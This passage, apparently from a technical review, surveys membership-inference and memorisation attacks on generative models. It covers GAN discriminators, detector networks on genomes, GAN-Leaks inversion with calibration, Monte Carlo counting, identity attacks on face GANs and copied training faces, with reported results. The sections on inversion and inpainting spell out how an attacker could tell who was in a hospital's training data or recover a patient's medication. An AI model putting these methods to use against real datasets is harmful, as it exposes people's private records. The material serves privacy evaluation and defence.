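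Not every discriminator overfits this badly. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, ran the white-box attack on MuseGAN, which composes music for five instruments. When half of the candidates were members, the attack found 50% of them, no better than guessing. To provoke overfitting, they trained a second model ten times as long on a fifth as many samples, and the attack found 11% of the members, against 10% for guessing. It classified 82% of all candidates correctly, but only because most were non-members and it labelled most of them as such. Chow and colleagues suggest that their models may not have overfitted enough, or that music is too repetitive for training pieces to stand out.

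In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023), a simpler discriminator weakened the attack on a GAN trained on handwritten digits by narrowing the gap between scores on training and held-out images, but it could not rule the attack out. On faces, Hayes and colleagues tested two standard remedies for overfitting. Weight normalisation, which rescales the network's parameters, barely helped. Dropout, which switches off random connections during training, cut the attack's advantage over guessing from 89% to 70% for the ten most-pictured people and from 52% to 23% for a set of 500 people, but training took much longer. Under differential privacy, the attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5 and reached 85% at ε = 28.3, but the images were very poor whenever ε was below 10.

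### Adding fresh records from the population

Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, gave the attacker real records from the same population that were not in the training set. The attacker trains a network, the Detector, to tell the GAN's output from these records, then runs a candidate record through it. The Detector is more likely to classify a record as synthetic if it was in the training set, whereas in the white-box attack training records score as more real.

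Olagoke and colleagues prove that this is the best possible attack in an idealised case. Let P be the distribution of the population and T the distribution that picks a training record at random. Suppose that the generator draws from P with probability β and from T otherwise, so that

$$G(x) = \beta P(x) + (1-\beta)\,T(x)$$

Here G(x) is the probability that the generator outputs record x. Dividing by P(x) gives

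$$\frac{G(x)}{P(x)} = \beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}$$

The right-hand side rises whenever T(x)/P(x) does, so G(x)/P(x) and T(x)/P(x) rank the candidates in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by T(x)/P(x) gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate. An ideal Detector ranks candidates by G(x)/P(x), which the attacker can learn without seeing T.

Suppose the hospital's generator copies a random patient 10% of the time and otherwise draws uniformly from the 100,000 people in the district. Each draw then has a probability of 0.000109 of producing a given patient's row and 0.000009 of producing any other given person's, so a patient's row turns up about 12 times as often. Real GANs don't work like this, and Olagoke and colleagues regard the theorem as an explanation of why the Detector beats guessing, not as proof that no better attack exists.

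Hayes and colleagues had tried almost the same thing. They trained a network to separate the target's images from a fifth of the non-members, and it did no better than guessing on faces or objects. Olagoke and colleagues extended the Detector into ADIS, which also uses a candidate's distance to synthetic and fresh records and the density of each kind around it.

They tested the attacks on GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and on human genomes. The genomic data were their only tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each position in the DNA where people commonly differ by one letter. They trained a GAN of the original 2014 design on the genomes of 3,000 people from 1000 Genomes, a public collection. They also trained WGAN-GP, a later design with more stable training, on 6,500 people from dbGaP, a US research database. The table gives the share of members identified at three false-positive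 rates. The genome rows are for ADIS, and the image row is for a Detector that used features from an existing image-recognition network.

| Target | At 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GAN, 805 positions | 26.9% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Original GAN, 10,000 positions | 12.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| WGAN-GP, 805 positions | 15.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| WGAN-GP, 5,000 positions | 28.7% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
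| WGAN-GP, 10,000 positions | 24.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Four GANs on CIFAR-10 | 9.3–11.6% | 0.8–2.2% | 0–0.2% |

The genomic GANs leaked clearly, but the image GANs leaked very little. Olagoke and colleagues report that attacks on the image GANs detected members at two to six times the rate of guessing, but they chose the best attack for each GAN and used very low false-positive rates. The image test had about 1,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% allows one false positive. At that rate, one distance-based attack detected exactly 0.6% of members for all four GANs, which suggests that it ranked the same few images highest each time. The genomic results at 0.1% are also uncertain because each test had about 500 non-members, though they are averages over 11 training runs. The image GANs were trained on 50,000 images, over eight times as many as Hayes and colleagues' DCGAN, which probably reduced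 the leakage.

In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks against nine generators on 48 more ordinary tabular datasets. The attackers had only a synthetic table and a reference table from the same population. The table version of LOGAN trains a GAN on the synthetic table and uses its discriminator to separate synthetic rows from reference rows. It ranked ninth of the ten by average AUC rank, while a version with an ordinary classifier in place of the discriminator ranked fourth. No attack was best in every case, so Ward and colleagues recommend running all of them and reporting the worst result for privacy.

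By that measure, CTGAN had an average AUC of 0.544, and the best attack identified 2.8% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Picking the best of ten attacks after seeing the results inflates such figures, especially on small datasets. PATE-GAN, which was designed to satisfy differential privacy, also had 2.8% at ε = 1, about ten times what the guarantee allows. Either that software broke its guarantee or much of the 2.8% is noise. Smaller training sets leaked more in the benchmark, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

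### Leakage without copying

Olagoke and colleagues also checked whether their genomic GANs had memorised training genomes. They generated about a million synthetic genomes and counted the positions at which each differed from the closest training genome. None matched completely, but a near copy that differed at only one of the 805 positions would have passed this check. Although the output contained no exact copies, the attack on WGAN-GP identified 6.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

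At those rates, being flagged raises a person's chance of having been in the training set to 86% if it was 50% beforehand, and to about 6% if it was 1%.

Published averages show how membership can leak when no record appears at all. Suppose that a study releases, for each DNA position j, the share m_j of its n participants who carry a certain variant, and that the share in the whole population is p_j. An attacker who has a person's genome, with x_j equal to 1 if the person carries the variant and 0 if not, can calculate

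$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - p_j)(m_j - p_j)$$

For someone outside the study, the terms average to zero. A participant's data shifts each m_j towards their own x_j by (x_j − p_j)/n, so their terms are slightly positive on average. Over d independent positions, these small shifts add up to a gap of √(d/n) standard deviations between participants and others, or 1.8 standard deviations with 10,000 positions and 3,000 participants. An early attack on genomic databases that used summary data led the US National Institutes of Health to restrict access to such data, a decision it later reversed.

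A GAN that learns these frequencies from its training set can reproduce the same signal in its synthetic genomes. Olagoke and colleagues used a version of this attack to identify 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate for WGAN-GP with 10,000 positions, but only 1.1% for the original GAN. Both results are far below what the formula predicts, probably because neighbouring positions vary together and the GANs reproduced the frequencies imperfectly. ADIS did better against both GANs.

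The hospital's table has six columns and 1,000 patients, so √(d/n) is 0.08, and its averages would reveal almost nothing about whether a typical patient was included. They would reveal more about a patient who stayed 200 days. If the other stays average 9 days with a standard deviation of 4, that patient raises the average by 0.19 days, more than the 0.13 days it would typically vary by chance.

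## GAN-Leaks: inverting the generator to test for membership

An attacker who can operate the generator can search for a synthetic record close to the target's by adjusting the latent vector until the output matches as closely as possible. This is called GAN inversion. An attacker who has only a synthetic table has to rely on one of its rows happening to be close. Chen and colleagues built a membership attack on GAN inversion, and their results directly test the idea that a GAN protects people because nobody can run it backwards.

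### From a record to the closest output

Chen and colleagues assume that the more likely a generator is to produce a record, the more likely it is that the record was in the training set. A GAN provides no formula for that probability, so they estimate it from k synthetic records:

$$P(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-L(x,\,G(z_i))}$$

L is the distance between the target's record x and a synthetic one. Because the terms shrink quickly with distance, the closest synthetic record accounts for nearly all of the sum. For example, with synthetic records at distances 1, 5 and 8, the closest accounts for 98%. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the sum and keep only the distance from x to the closest output they can find. If that distance is below a threshold, they call x a member.

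The attacker's method for finding the closest output depends on their access to the generator. An attacker who sees only outputs draws 20,000 synthetic records and takes the one nearest to x. An attacker who can choose the latent vectors repeatedly changes one and checks whether the output has moved closer to x. An attacker with the generator's parameters can calculate which change to the latent vector reduces the distance fastest, and repeat this for up to 1,000 steps. Such a search can get stuck before it finds the closest output, so Chen and colleagues ran it from two starting points, the average latent vector and the one that produced the nearest sample, and kept the better result.

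The full distance has three parts:

$$L(x, G(z)) = \lambda_1 \lVert x - G(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{lpips}}(x, G(z)) + \lambda_3 \left(\lVert z\rVert_2^2 - \dim(z)\right)^2$$

The first part adds up the squared differences between x and the generator's output, pixel by pixel for images or column by column for tables. The second compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures, and it reduced the blur in reconstructed faces. The third penalises latent vectors of unusual length. A list of 100 random numbers from a standard bell curve has a squared length of about 100, so the penalty grows as the search moves far from that value. Without it, the search might reproduce x from a latent vector that the generator would practically never receive, which would reveal little about what the generator tends to produce. For faces, Chen and colleagues weighted the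 three parts 1, 0.2 and 0.001. For other data, they used only the first.

### Exact inversion is hard, but attackers don't need it

Inverting a generator can be very hard in theory. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that, even for a four-layer network, deciding whether any latent vector produces a given output exactly is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that, under a standard conjecture, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the latent vector. But the proofs use networks constructed to encode hard logic problems, and according to the 2023 paper, a "good enough" point is often sufficient in practice.

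Chen and colleagues tested the search on four GANs trained on faces. They used images that the generators had produced themselves, so an exact latent vector existed for each one. The search recovered between 99.25% and 99.89% of the images with an error too small to see. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives conditions under which the solution is unique, but a membership attacker doesn't need a unique solution.

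The latent vector of a synthetic face is only a list of random numbers, so the privacy risk depends on how close the search gets to a *real* face, and whether it gets closer to training faces than to other real faces. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) had already used such searches on images the generator had not seen, to find out how it behaves outside its training data.

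### Records that are easy for any generator

The distance alone is a poor guide to membership. A 70-year-old who stayed a week resembles many synthetic rows, even if the hospital never treated that person. A 97-year-old who stayed 200 days is hard to match, even for a generator that learned from that very record. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second GAN, the reference, on similar records that don't include the target's. They subtract the reference's distance from that of the GAN under attack:

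$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, \text{closest output of the target GAN}) - L(x, \text{closest output of the reference GAN})$$

GAN-Leaks calls this calibration. The invented figures below show how it could help an attacker who trains a reference GAN on data from patients at another hospital.

| Person | In the training set? | Distance, hospital's GAN | Distance, reference GAN | Calibrated distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
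| 68-year-old, 8 days | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 70-year-old, 7 days | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 97-year-old, 200 days | Yes | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| 95-year-old, 180 days | No | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

With the raw distances, the attacker must set the threshold above 1.5 to identify the 97-year-old as a member, but that also flags the 70-year-old non-member. The AUC over these four people is 0.75. After calibration, any threshold between −0.2 and 0 separates members from non-members, and the AUC is 1.

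Chen and colleagues also derive calibration from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the generator's parameters and ℓ(x, θ) the distance from x to its closest output. Under their assumptions, the evidence for membership is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid x \text{ in training})}{P(\theta \mid x \text{ not in training})} = \frac{e^{-\ell(x,\theta)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\left[e^{-\ell(x,\theta')}\right]}$$

where the average is over generators trained without x. If all of those reproduce x about equally well, a single reference GAN can stand in for the average, and the logarithm of the ratio is minus the calibrated distance. When half the candidates are members, the probability of membership is then

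$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{L_{\text{cal}}(x)}}$$

The probability for the 97-year-old is 92%, but it depends on the scale of the distances. Doubling them all would raise it to 99% without adding evidence, so the ranking of the candidates is more trustworthy than the probabilities.

### Faces, medical records and locations

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on celebrity photographs from CelebA, medical records of 41,307 intensive-care patients, and the movements of 34,336 Instagram users in New York. Each medical record had 1,071 yes-or-no entries, and each Instagram user's record contained their position at 2,024 points in time. The five target models were PGGAN (a GAN for realistic images), WGAN-GP, DCGAN, MedGAN (designed for medical records) and VAEGAN (a hybrid of a GAN and a VAE).

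The table gives the AUC without calibration. "Outputs" means the attacker took the nearest of 20,000 samples, and "generator" means the attacker searched with the published parameters.

| Target and access | 512 training records | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, PGGAN, outputs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | – | 0.51 |
| Faces, PGGAN, generator | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | – | 0.55 |
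| Medical, WGAN-GP, outputs | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | – |
| Medical, WGAN-GP, generator | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 | – |
| Medical, MedGAN, outputs | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |
| Medical, MedGAN, generator | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | – |
| Locations, WGAN-GP, outputs | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Locations, WGAN-GP, generator | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

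When the GANs were trained on 512 faces or fewer, the attack's AUC was at least 0.97 for both PGGAN and WGAN-GP, even if the attacker had only the generator's outputs. The AUC fell steadily as the training set grew. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as still effective at 20,000 faces, 8,192 medical records and 2,048 location records, but the AUC at those sizes was only 0.52 to 0.55. They attribute the lower size limits for medical and location data to the strong similarity between members and non-members.

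Calibration raised the generator attack's AUC on location data from 0.55 to 0.73 with 2,048 records and from 0.49 to 0.57 with 10,000. For WGAN-GP on medical records, it raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.75 with 4,096 records.

The benefit of the search over a simple comparison with samples varied widely. On the location data it added almost nothing, perhaps because a generator trained on few records produces mostly near copies of them, so 20,000 samples already include the best match. Against MedGAN trained on 512 records, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.72. By this test, a hospital that published only synthetic rows from MedGAN would have looked nearly safe, but much less so if it had also published the generator.

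The hospital's table has 1,000 patients, so the closest results are those for 1,024 records, where the AUC on intensive-care data ranged from 0.52 to 0.82. But the intensive-care data had 1,071 columns and the hospital's table has six, so the hospital's generator has less detail to retain and an attacker has less to match. Ward and colleagues' average AUC of 0.544 for CTGAN, over 48 tables with at most 100 columns each, is probably a better guide. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a GAN trained on fewer than 10,000 records is highly likely to reveal who was in its training data. Their results support this for some designs, but not for MedGAN when the attacker has only its outputs.

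Chen and colleagues didn't report how many members the attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, so an attack with an AUC of 0.55 could still identify a few people with near certainty.

### When the training set includes all of a person's photographs

The face results above come from photographs chosen at random, so the same celebrity could appear among both members and non-members. Chen and colleagues also built a training set of 20,000 by choosing people at random and including all of each person's photographs. The table compares the two selection methods for an attacker who has the generator's parameters.

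| Target | Random photographs | All photographs of chosen people | The same, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGGAN | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| VAEGAN | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The attack works better when the generator was trained on many pictures of the same person. This is arguably the more realistic case, since a hospital that trains on scans will usually include every scan it has of a patient. An attacker who saw only the generator's outputs never scored above 0.54, even with calibration, whereas LOGAN's discriminator attack reached 0.91 against PGGAN. Training with added noise weakened the search attack, but it still did better than guessing.

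Calibration helped more when the attacker had the generator's parameters, partly because that attacker knows the target's design and can train a reference GAN of the same kind. The gain for VAEGAN was 0.13 (the paper's text gives 0.2, but its appendix doesn't support that figure). VAEGAN produced the worst images of the four but was the most exposed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which explicitly rewards reproducing training images. A plain VAE, trained on that objective alone, was even more exposed, with an AUC of 0.94.

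### Counting nearby samples

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, published a related attack that needs only outputs. The attacker draws n synthetic records g₁ to gₙ and calculates the share that fall within a small distance ε of the target's record:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x, g_i) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

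The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The attack is named after Monte Carlo integration, which estimates a probability by counting random samples. Hilprecht and colleagues credit the attack's success to ignoring samples further away than ε. An earlier method that gave every sample some weight did no better than guessing.

The Monte Carlo attack worked best when ε was the median distance from each candidate to its nearest generated sample. Half the candidates then have at least one sample within ε, and the attacker labels that half as members. Ranking candidates by distance to their nearest sample and taking the closest half gives the same result, so the attack in its best form is the simplest version of GAN-Leaks with a different distance measure.

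That way of measuring matters a lot. For digits and clothes, Hilprecht and colleagues got their best results by first reducing each picture to its 40 most important patterns of variation. They trained GANs and VAEs on about 6,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, or about 5,000 of objects, and drew a million samples from each model. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On clothes, the attack was right 51.6% of the time against the GAN and 54.3% against the VAE. On objects, it was right 51.3% and 51.8% of the time.

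An accuracy of 51.6% is useless for testing whether one person's record was in the training data, but Hilprecht and colleagues also proposed testing a set of records together. Suppose a regulator suspects that a company trained its model on a particular set of records without permission. The regulator takes 100 of those records and 100 comparable ones that the company could not have used, uses the attack to rank all 200, and checks which group has more records in the top half. Testing sets this way raised the accuracy against the GANs to 70% on clothes, 65% on objects and 75% on digits.

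If membership made no difference, the top half would contain 50 of the 100 suspect records on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An accuracy of 51.6% raises the average to 51.6, or by 0.45 standard deviations, and the attack then correctly identifies the suspect group as members about 67% of the time. With more suspect records, a small bias becomes easier to detect.

Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that GANs are less exposed than VAEs. Their clearest evidence came from digits, where the group test succeeded 75% of the time against GANs and almost always against VAEs. On objects, the gap between 65% and 73% was within the margin of error. The difference also seems to depend on the data and the attacker's access. With 20,000 faces, Chen and colleagues' attack scored 0.54 against both PGGAN and the VAE when it used outputs alone. The VAE was more vulnerable when the attacker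 could choose the latent vectors (0.58 against PGGAN, 0.73 against the VAE), and the gap widened when the attacker had the model's parameters (0.68 and 0.94). On tabular data, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, found no evidence that VAEs are more vulnerable. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, CTGAN's VAE counterpart had an average AUC of 0.551, barely above CTGAN's.

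### Later attacks

*An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network*, by researchers at the University of Isfahan, replaces the separate search for each record with a single network. The attacker draws 12,800 samples from the published generator and, keeping the generator's parameters fixed, trains an encoder to map each sample to a latent vector from which the generator reproduces it. The attacker then passes each candidate record through the encoder and the generator, and labels those with the smallest reconstruction errors as members. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier attack trained a new network for every record, which is much slower.

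On digits, clothes and faces, with 64 to 4,096 training images, the encoder attack was about 19% more accurate on average than GAN-Leaks' search. One possible reason is that the encoder was trained only on typical generator output, so it cannot get the generator to match an unfamiliar image as closely as a direct search can. But for WGAN-GP on digits, the encoder attack did no better than guessing once the training set exceeded about 15,000 images. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly describes GAN-Leaks as accurate below 1,000 images and weaker on large datasets.

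Van Breugel and colleagues object to the uncalibrated attacks' assumption that a record close to synthetic ones is more likely to be a training record. If many synthetic patients are about 70 and stayed a week, the generator may have overfitted to someone, or there may simply be many such patients, and an attacker can't tell which from the synthetic data alone. The result can also depend on the scale the attacker uses. For a real stay of 200 days, a synthetic stay of 150 days is closer than one of 260 when measured in days, but 260 is closer on a logarithmic scale. Van Breugel and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the density of synthetic records around x by the density of real ones, the same ratio that Olagoke and colleagues' Detector estimates. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it cancels. They treat GAN-Leaks' calibration as a crude special case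 of this ratio.

Calibration by distance did not always help in their tests. They used synthetic records of heart-failure patients from a table-generating VAE to score a set of candidates, half of whom were members. Among the highest-scoring fifth, 86% were members under their own attack, 75% under plain GAN-Leaks and 57% under the calibrated version. Subtracting one noisy distance from another may have added more noise than it removed. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, a calibrated nearest-record attack ranked third of ten by average AUC rank, the plain version fifth and the Monte Carlo attack eighth.

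Van Breugel and colleagues consider attacks on the generator less dangerous than attacks on published data, because an organisation can avoid them by keeping the model private. They also advise limiting the number of synthetic records. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 20,000 faces, the calibrated attack's AUC against PGGAN rose from 0.51 with 64 samples to 0.55 with 100,000. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still includes the distance and Monte Carlo attacks among its standard tests of synthetic data, but *ReMIA* (2026) describes attacks with shadow models as the state of the art.

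### What the search gives an attacker

GAN-Leaks works only if the attacker already has the target's record. Its search returns a distance and an imperfect copy of that record, so the attacker learns only whether the person was probably in the training set. Ganev and De Cristofaro put attacks that extract whole training records in a separate category, reconstruction.

The same search could also help an attacker with an incomplete record. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* mentions inpainting, or filling in the missing part of a picture, as a use of GAN inversion. With the hospital's generator, the attacker would search for latent vectors whose output matches a neighbour's age, sex, postcode, admission date and length of stay, then read the medication from that output.

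The generator would return a medication for anyone, including people the hospital never treated. For a 70-year-old with an ordinary stay, that medication would mostly reflect a general pattern. The generator could not have learned such a pattern for the 97-year-old who stayed 200 days, because there are no similar patients. If nearly all the matching latent vectors gave the same medication, it might well come from that patient's own row.

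## Face generators that reproduce images or people from the training set

A membership attack such as GAN-Leaks requires the attacker to already have the record being tested. When a generator copies its training data, even people who have no records can see a real person in its output. A GAN can reveal that a record was in its training set without copying anything, as the genomic GANs did. It can also copy a few records while a membership attack's AUC stays close to 0.5.

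A face generator may reproduce a training photograph almost pixel for pixel. It may also produce a new image of a person from the training set in a different pose.

### Recognising a person without having the photograph

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested whether face GANs generate new pictures of people in their training sets. The title of their paper, *This Person (Probably) Exists*, refers to the popular website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows visitors faces made by a GAN. Their "identity membership attack" is designed to determine whether a person was in the training set, without needing any of the photographs the GAN trained on.

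The attacker starts with a list of people and other photographs of them, and trains a face-recognition network to tell them apart. The attacker then generates twice as many faces as there are people on the list, uses the network to match each face to the person it most resembles, and counts the matches for each person. If the generated faces resembled everyone on the list equally often, each person would have about two matches. The attacker infers that anyone whose count reaches a threshold was in the training set. The threshold is 2 in the lenient version of the attack and 20 in the strict version.

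The main experiment used VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs. The list had 8,631 people, and the recognition network correctly identified the person in 86% of real photographs. Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, on roughly 350 photographs each of 30 to 880 of these people. The table gives the results at the strict threshold, with the numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

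| People in the training set | People named | Correctly named | Share correct | Share correct by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 69 | 17 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 58 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 0.7% |
| 111 | 59 | 41 | 69% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 49 | 37 | 76% | 2.5% |
| 440 | 28 | 12 | 43% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 21 | 3 | 14% | 10.2% |

When the training set had 220 people, the attack found 17% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.14%. With 880 people, it was little better than guessing. LSGAN, which had about a tenth as many parameters, stopped leaking with fewer people. The share of correct names fell from 80% with 58 people to 9% with 111, perhaps because the network was too small to retain so many faces. But the number of people alone doesn't reliably predict leakage. On a second collection, CASIA-WebFace, the attack on an LSGAN trained on 220 people named 20, all correctly, while the same attack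 on StyleGAN did worse than guessing.

Having many people in the training set also doesn't protect those who appear in it most often. Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were among the 80. The scoring counted the other 14 as errors, although some may have been among the 2,000.

Everyone the attack was meant to find had at least 150 photographs in the training set, which is normal for celebrities but rare for patients, so the experiments provide little evidence about people with a single scan. The attack also cannot identify anyone who is missing from the attacker's list. Webster and colleagues suggest a realistic case where neither limit would matter much. A biometrics company releases a generator trained on photographs of its customers, and a competitor uses it to find out which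 customers they share.

### Tests for copied images

Papers on new GANs often show a few generated images beside their nearest neighbours in the training set as evidence that the model isn't copying. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* shows that this check can easily fail. If a generator outputs a training photograph flipped left to right, the nearest neighbour by pixel distance may be a different photograph. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, add that finding no copies in a few samples doesn't rule out copies elsewhere in the output. They also warn about the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image quality, which measures how closely generated images as a group resemble real ones. A generator that reproduced its whole training set would get a nearly perfect FID.

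The latent-recovery test works in the other direction. It searches for the latent vector whose output comes closest to a given real image, first for training images and then for images held out of training. If the generator reproduces training images more accurately, it has overfitted. The researchers summarised this as a relative gap between median errors:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{error on held-out images} - \text{error on training images}}{\text{error on held-out images}}$$

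Three GANs trained on 26,000 celebrity faces had gaps of between 0.7% and 2.2%, too small for a statistical test to distinguish from chance. GLO, a non-adversarial method that learns to reproduce each training image from its own latent vector, had a gap of 97% when trained on 128 images and 18% when trained on 8,192.

The researchers concluded that overfitting was undetectable in pure GANs. But with 26,000 training images it was also undetectable in GLO (the gap was 3.7%), and they could not compare GANs trained on small sets because image quality collapsed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a large training set protects against overfitting than that GANs do. They also noted that a GAN trained on photographs of towers produced recognisable Eiffel Towers.

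Pixel distance has a further weakness, which Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran into when they looked for copies of CIFAR-10 images. Even a very strict distance threshold picked out almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes, which look alike whether or not a model copies. They therefore compared the distance between a generated image x and a training image x̂ with the distances typical of that part of the dataset:

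$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{0.5 \times \text{average distance to the 50 nearest training images}}$$

Suppose a generated sky lies 0.06 from its nearest training image and about 0.06 from 50 others. Its score is 2, and it resembles many training images about equally. A generated car that lies 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.2 from the next 50 has a score of 0.7. The car is more likely to be a copy because its score is lower, even though it lies slightly farther from its nearest training image than the sky does.

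### How copying depends on the training set

In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) used the normal training procedures to train StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, a large GAN for varied images, on subsets of 200 to 8,000 celebrity faces, 1,000 to 8,189 flowers, and 200 to 30,000 bedrooms. They drew 1,024 images from each generator and counted the share that lay within a fixed pixel distance of some training image. This test misses flipped or shifted copies, but it was enough for their purpose of showing that GANs do copy.

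The generators produced almost exact copies when trained on small subsets. The supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports that with 1,000 flower images, 90% of BigGAN's images and 63% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies. Those figures use a looser threshold than the main results, so they include some images that people might not call copies. The share of copies fell steadily as the subsets grew, and was close to zero for BigGAN on the larger sets of faces and bedrooms.

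Feng and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline. They measured a dataset's complexity, μ, as its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. It was about 12 for 200 faces and 34 for 30,000 bedrooms. The share of copies P and the number of images N both followed simple functions of it:

$$P = a^{\,b\mu - c}, \qquad N = k\,e^{h\mu}$$

The letters a, b, c, k and h are fitted constants, with a slightly below 1. Solving the second equation for μ and substituting it into the first gives

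$$P = a^{-c}\left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{(b \ln a)/h}$$

The exponent is negative because ln a is negative. By this formula, copying falls as a power law in dataset size, which is slower than an exponential decline, although Feng and colleagues call the decline exponential in both complexity and size. Each doubling of the dataset cuts copying by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 images halves copying, halving it again takes 4,000 images in total, and a third halving takes 8,000.

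They offer the curve as a tool for estimating how many images a new dataset needs to limit copying. For half of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, the estimate was off by about 1,000 images or less, but for BigGAN on bedrooms it was off by almost 15 million. Simple images are another exception. Both GANs could reproduce handwritten digits exactly even when they trained on the whole standard set, whose complexity is about that of 200 faces.

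People hired online also rated the images. In three of the six combinations, their ratings were high when the GAN copied training images, fell as the dataset grew, and rose again once there were enough images to learn from. A developer who picks a model by how realistic its output looks may therefore pick one that copies.

The size of the training set matters because the discriminator's training objective averages over all N images, so each has a weight of 1/N. With a thousand images, a discriminator with millions of parameters can learn to recognise each one, and the generator can then fool it best by producing images close to real ones. With a million, the discriminator has to rely on features that many images share, so its gradient moves the generator towards general features of faces.

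An image that appears m times in a training set of N images has a weight of m/N, so one that appears 50 times among 50,000 counts as much as a single image in a set of 1,000. If every image appeared 1,000 times, the relative weights would be the same as if each appeared once. Feng and colleagues didn't study duplicates, and the direct evidence on the effect of duplication comes from diffusion models. When Carlini, Hayes and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and retrained a diffusion model, the number of training images it reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli and colleagues (2022) found that diffusion models also copied heavily from small datasets, even though these were unlikely to contain any duplicates.

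Even in a large dataset, a model may have very few examples of a particular kind, and it can memorise those. Van den Burg and Williams score the memorisation of record i by how much more probable it becomes when it is in the training set D:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \text{ without } x_i)$$

A GAN provides no formula for these probabilities, so they tested VAEs. The most memorised images weren't always outliers, and memorisation could begin early in training. Webster and colleagues recommend early stopping because StyleGAN's image quality stopped improving after about 17,000 training steps while their attack kept getting more precise. Stopping there avoids the extra leakage, but it doesn't remove what the model has already memorised.

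### New photographs of real people

Photographs of one person differ in pose, lighting and expression but show the same face. A generator trained on hundreds of them can learn the face and combine it with poses and lighting from other people's photographs. The resulting image may differ greatly in its pixels from every training image, while a face-recognition network still matches it to that person.

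Reproducing training images matters most for synthetic face datasets, which researchers build to train face-recognition systems without using photographs of real people taken from the web. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six of these datasets. They used a recognition network to compare every synthetic face with every image the generator had trained on, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs. All six datasets contained faces that several observers unanimously judged to match a training image, sometimes in a new pose or lighting. Two of the six, SFace and IDNet, came from StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN for limited data. Observers also found matches in DCFace, which was made with a diffusion model, even though its developers had already removed faces that were too similar to real ones.

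Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel relied on human judges because the recognition network matched almost every synthetic image to someone in the training data. The matches included images of children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart, and some images that contained no face.

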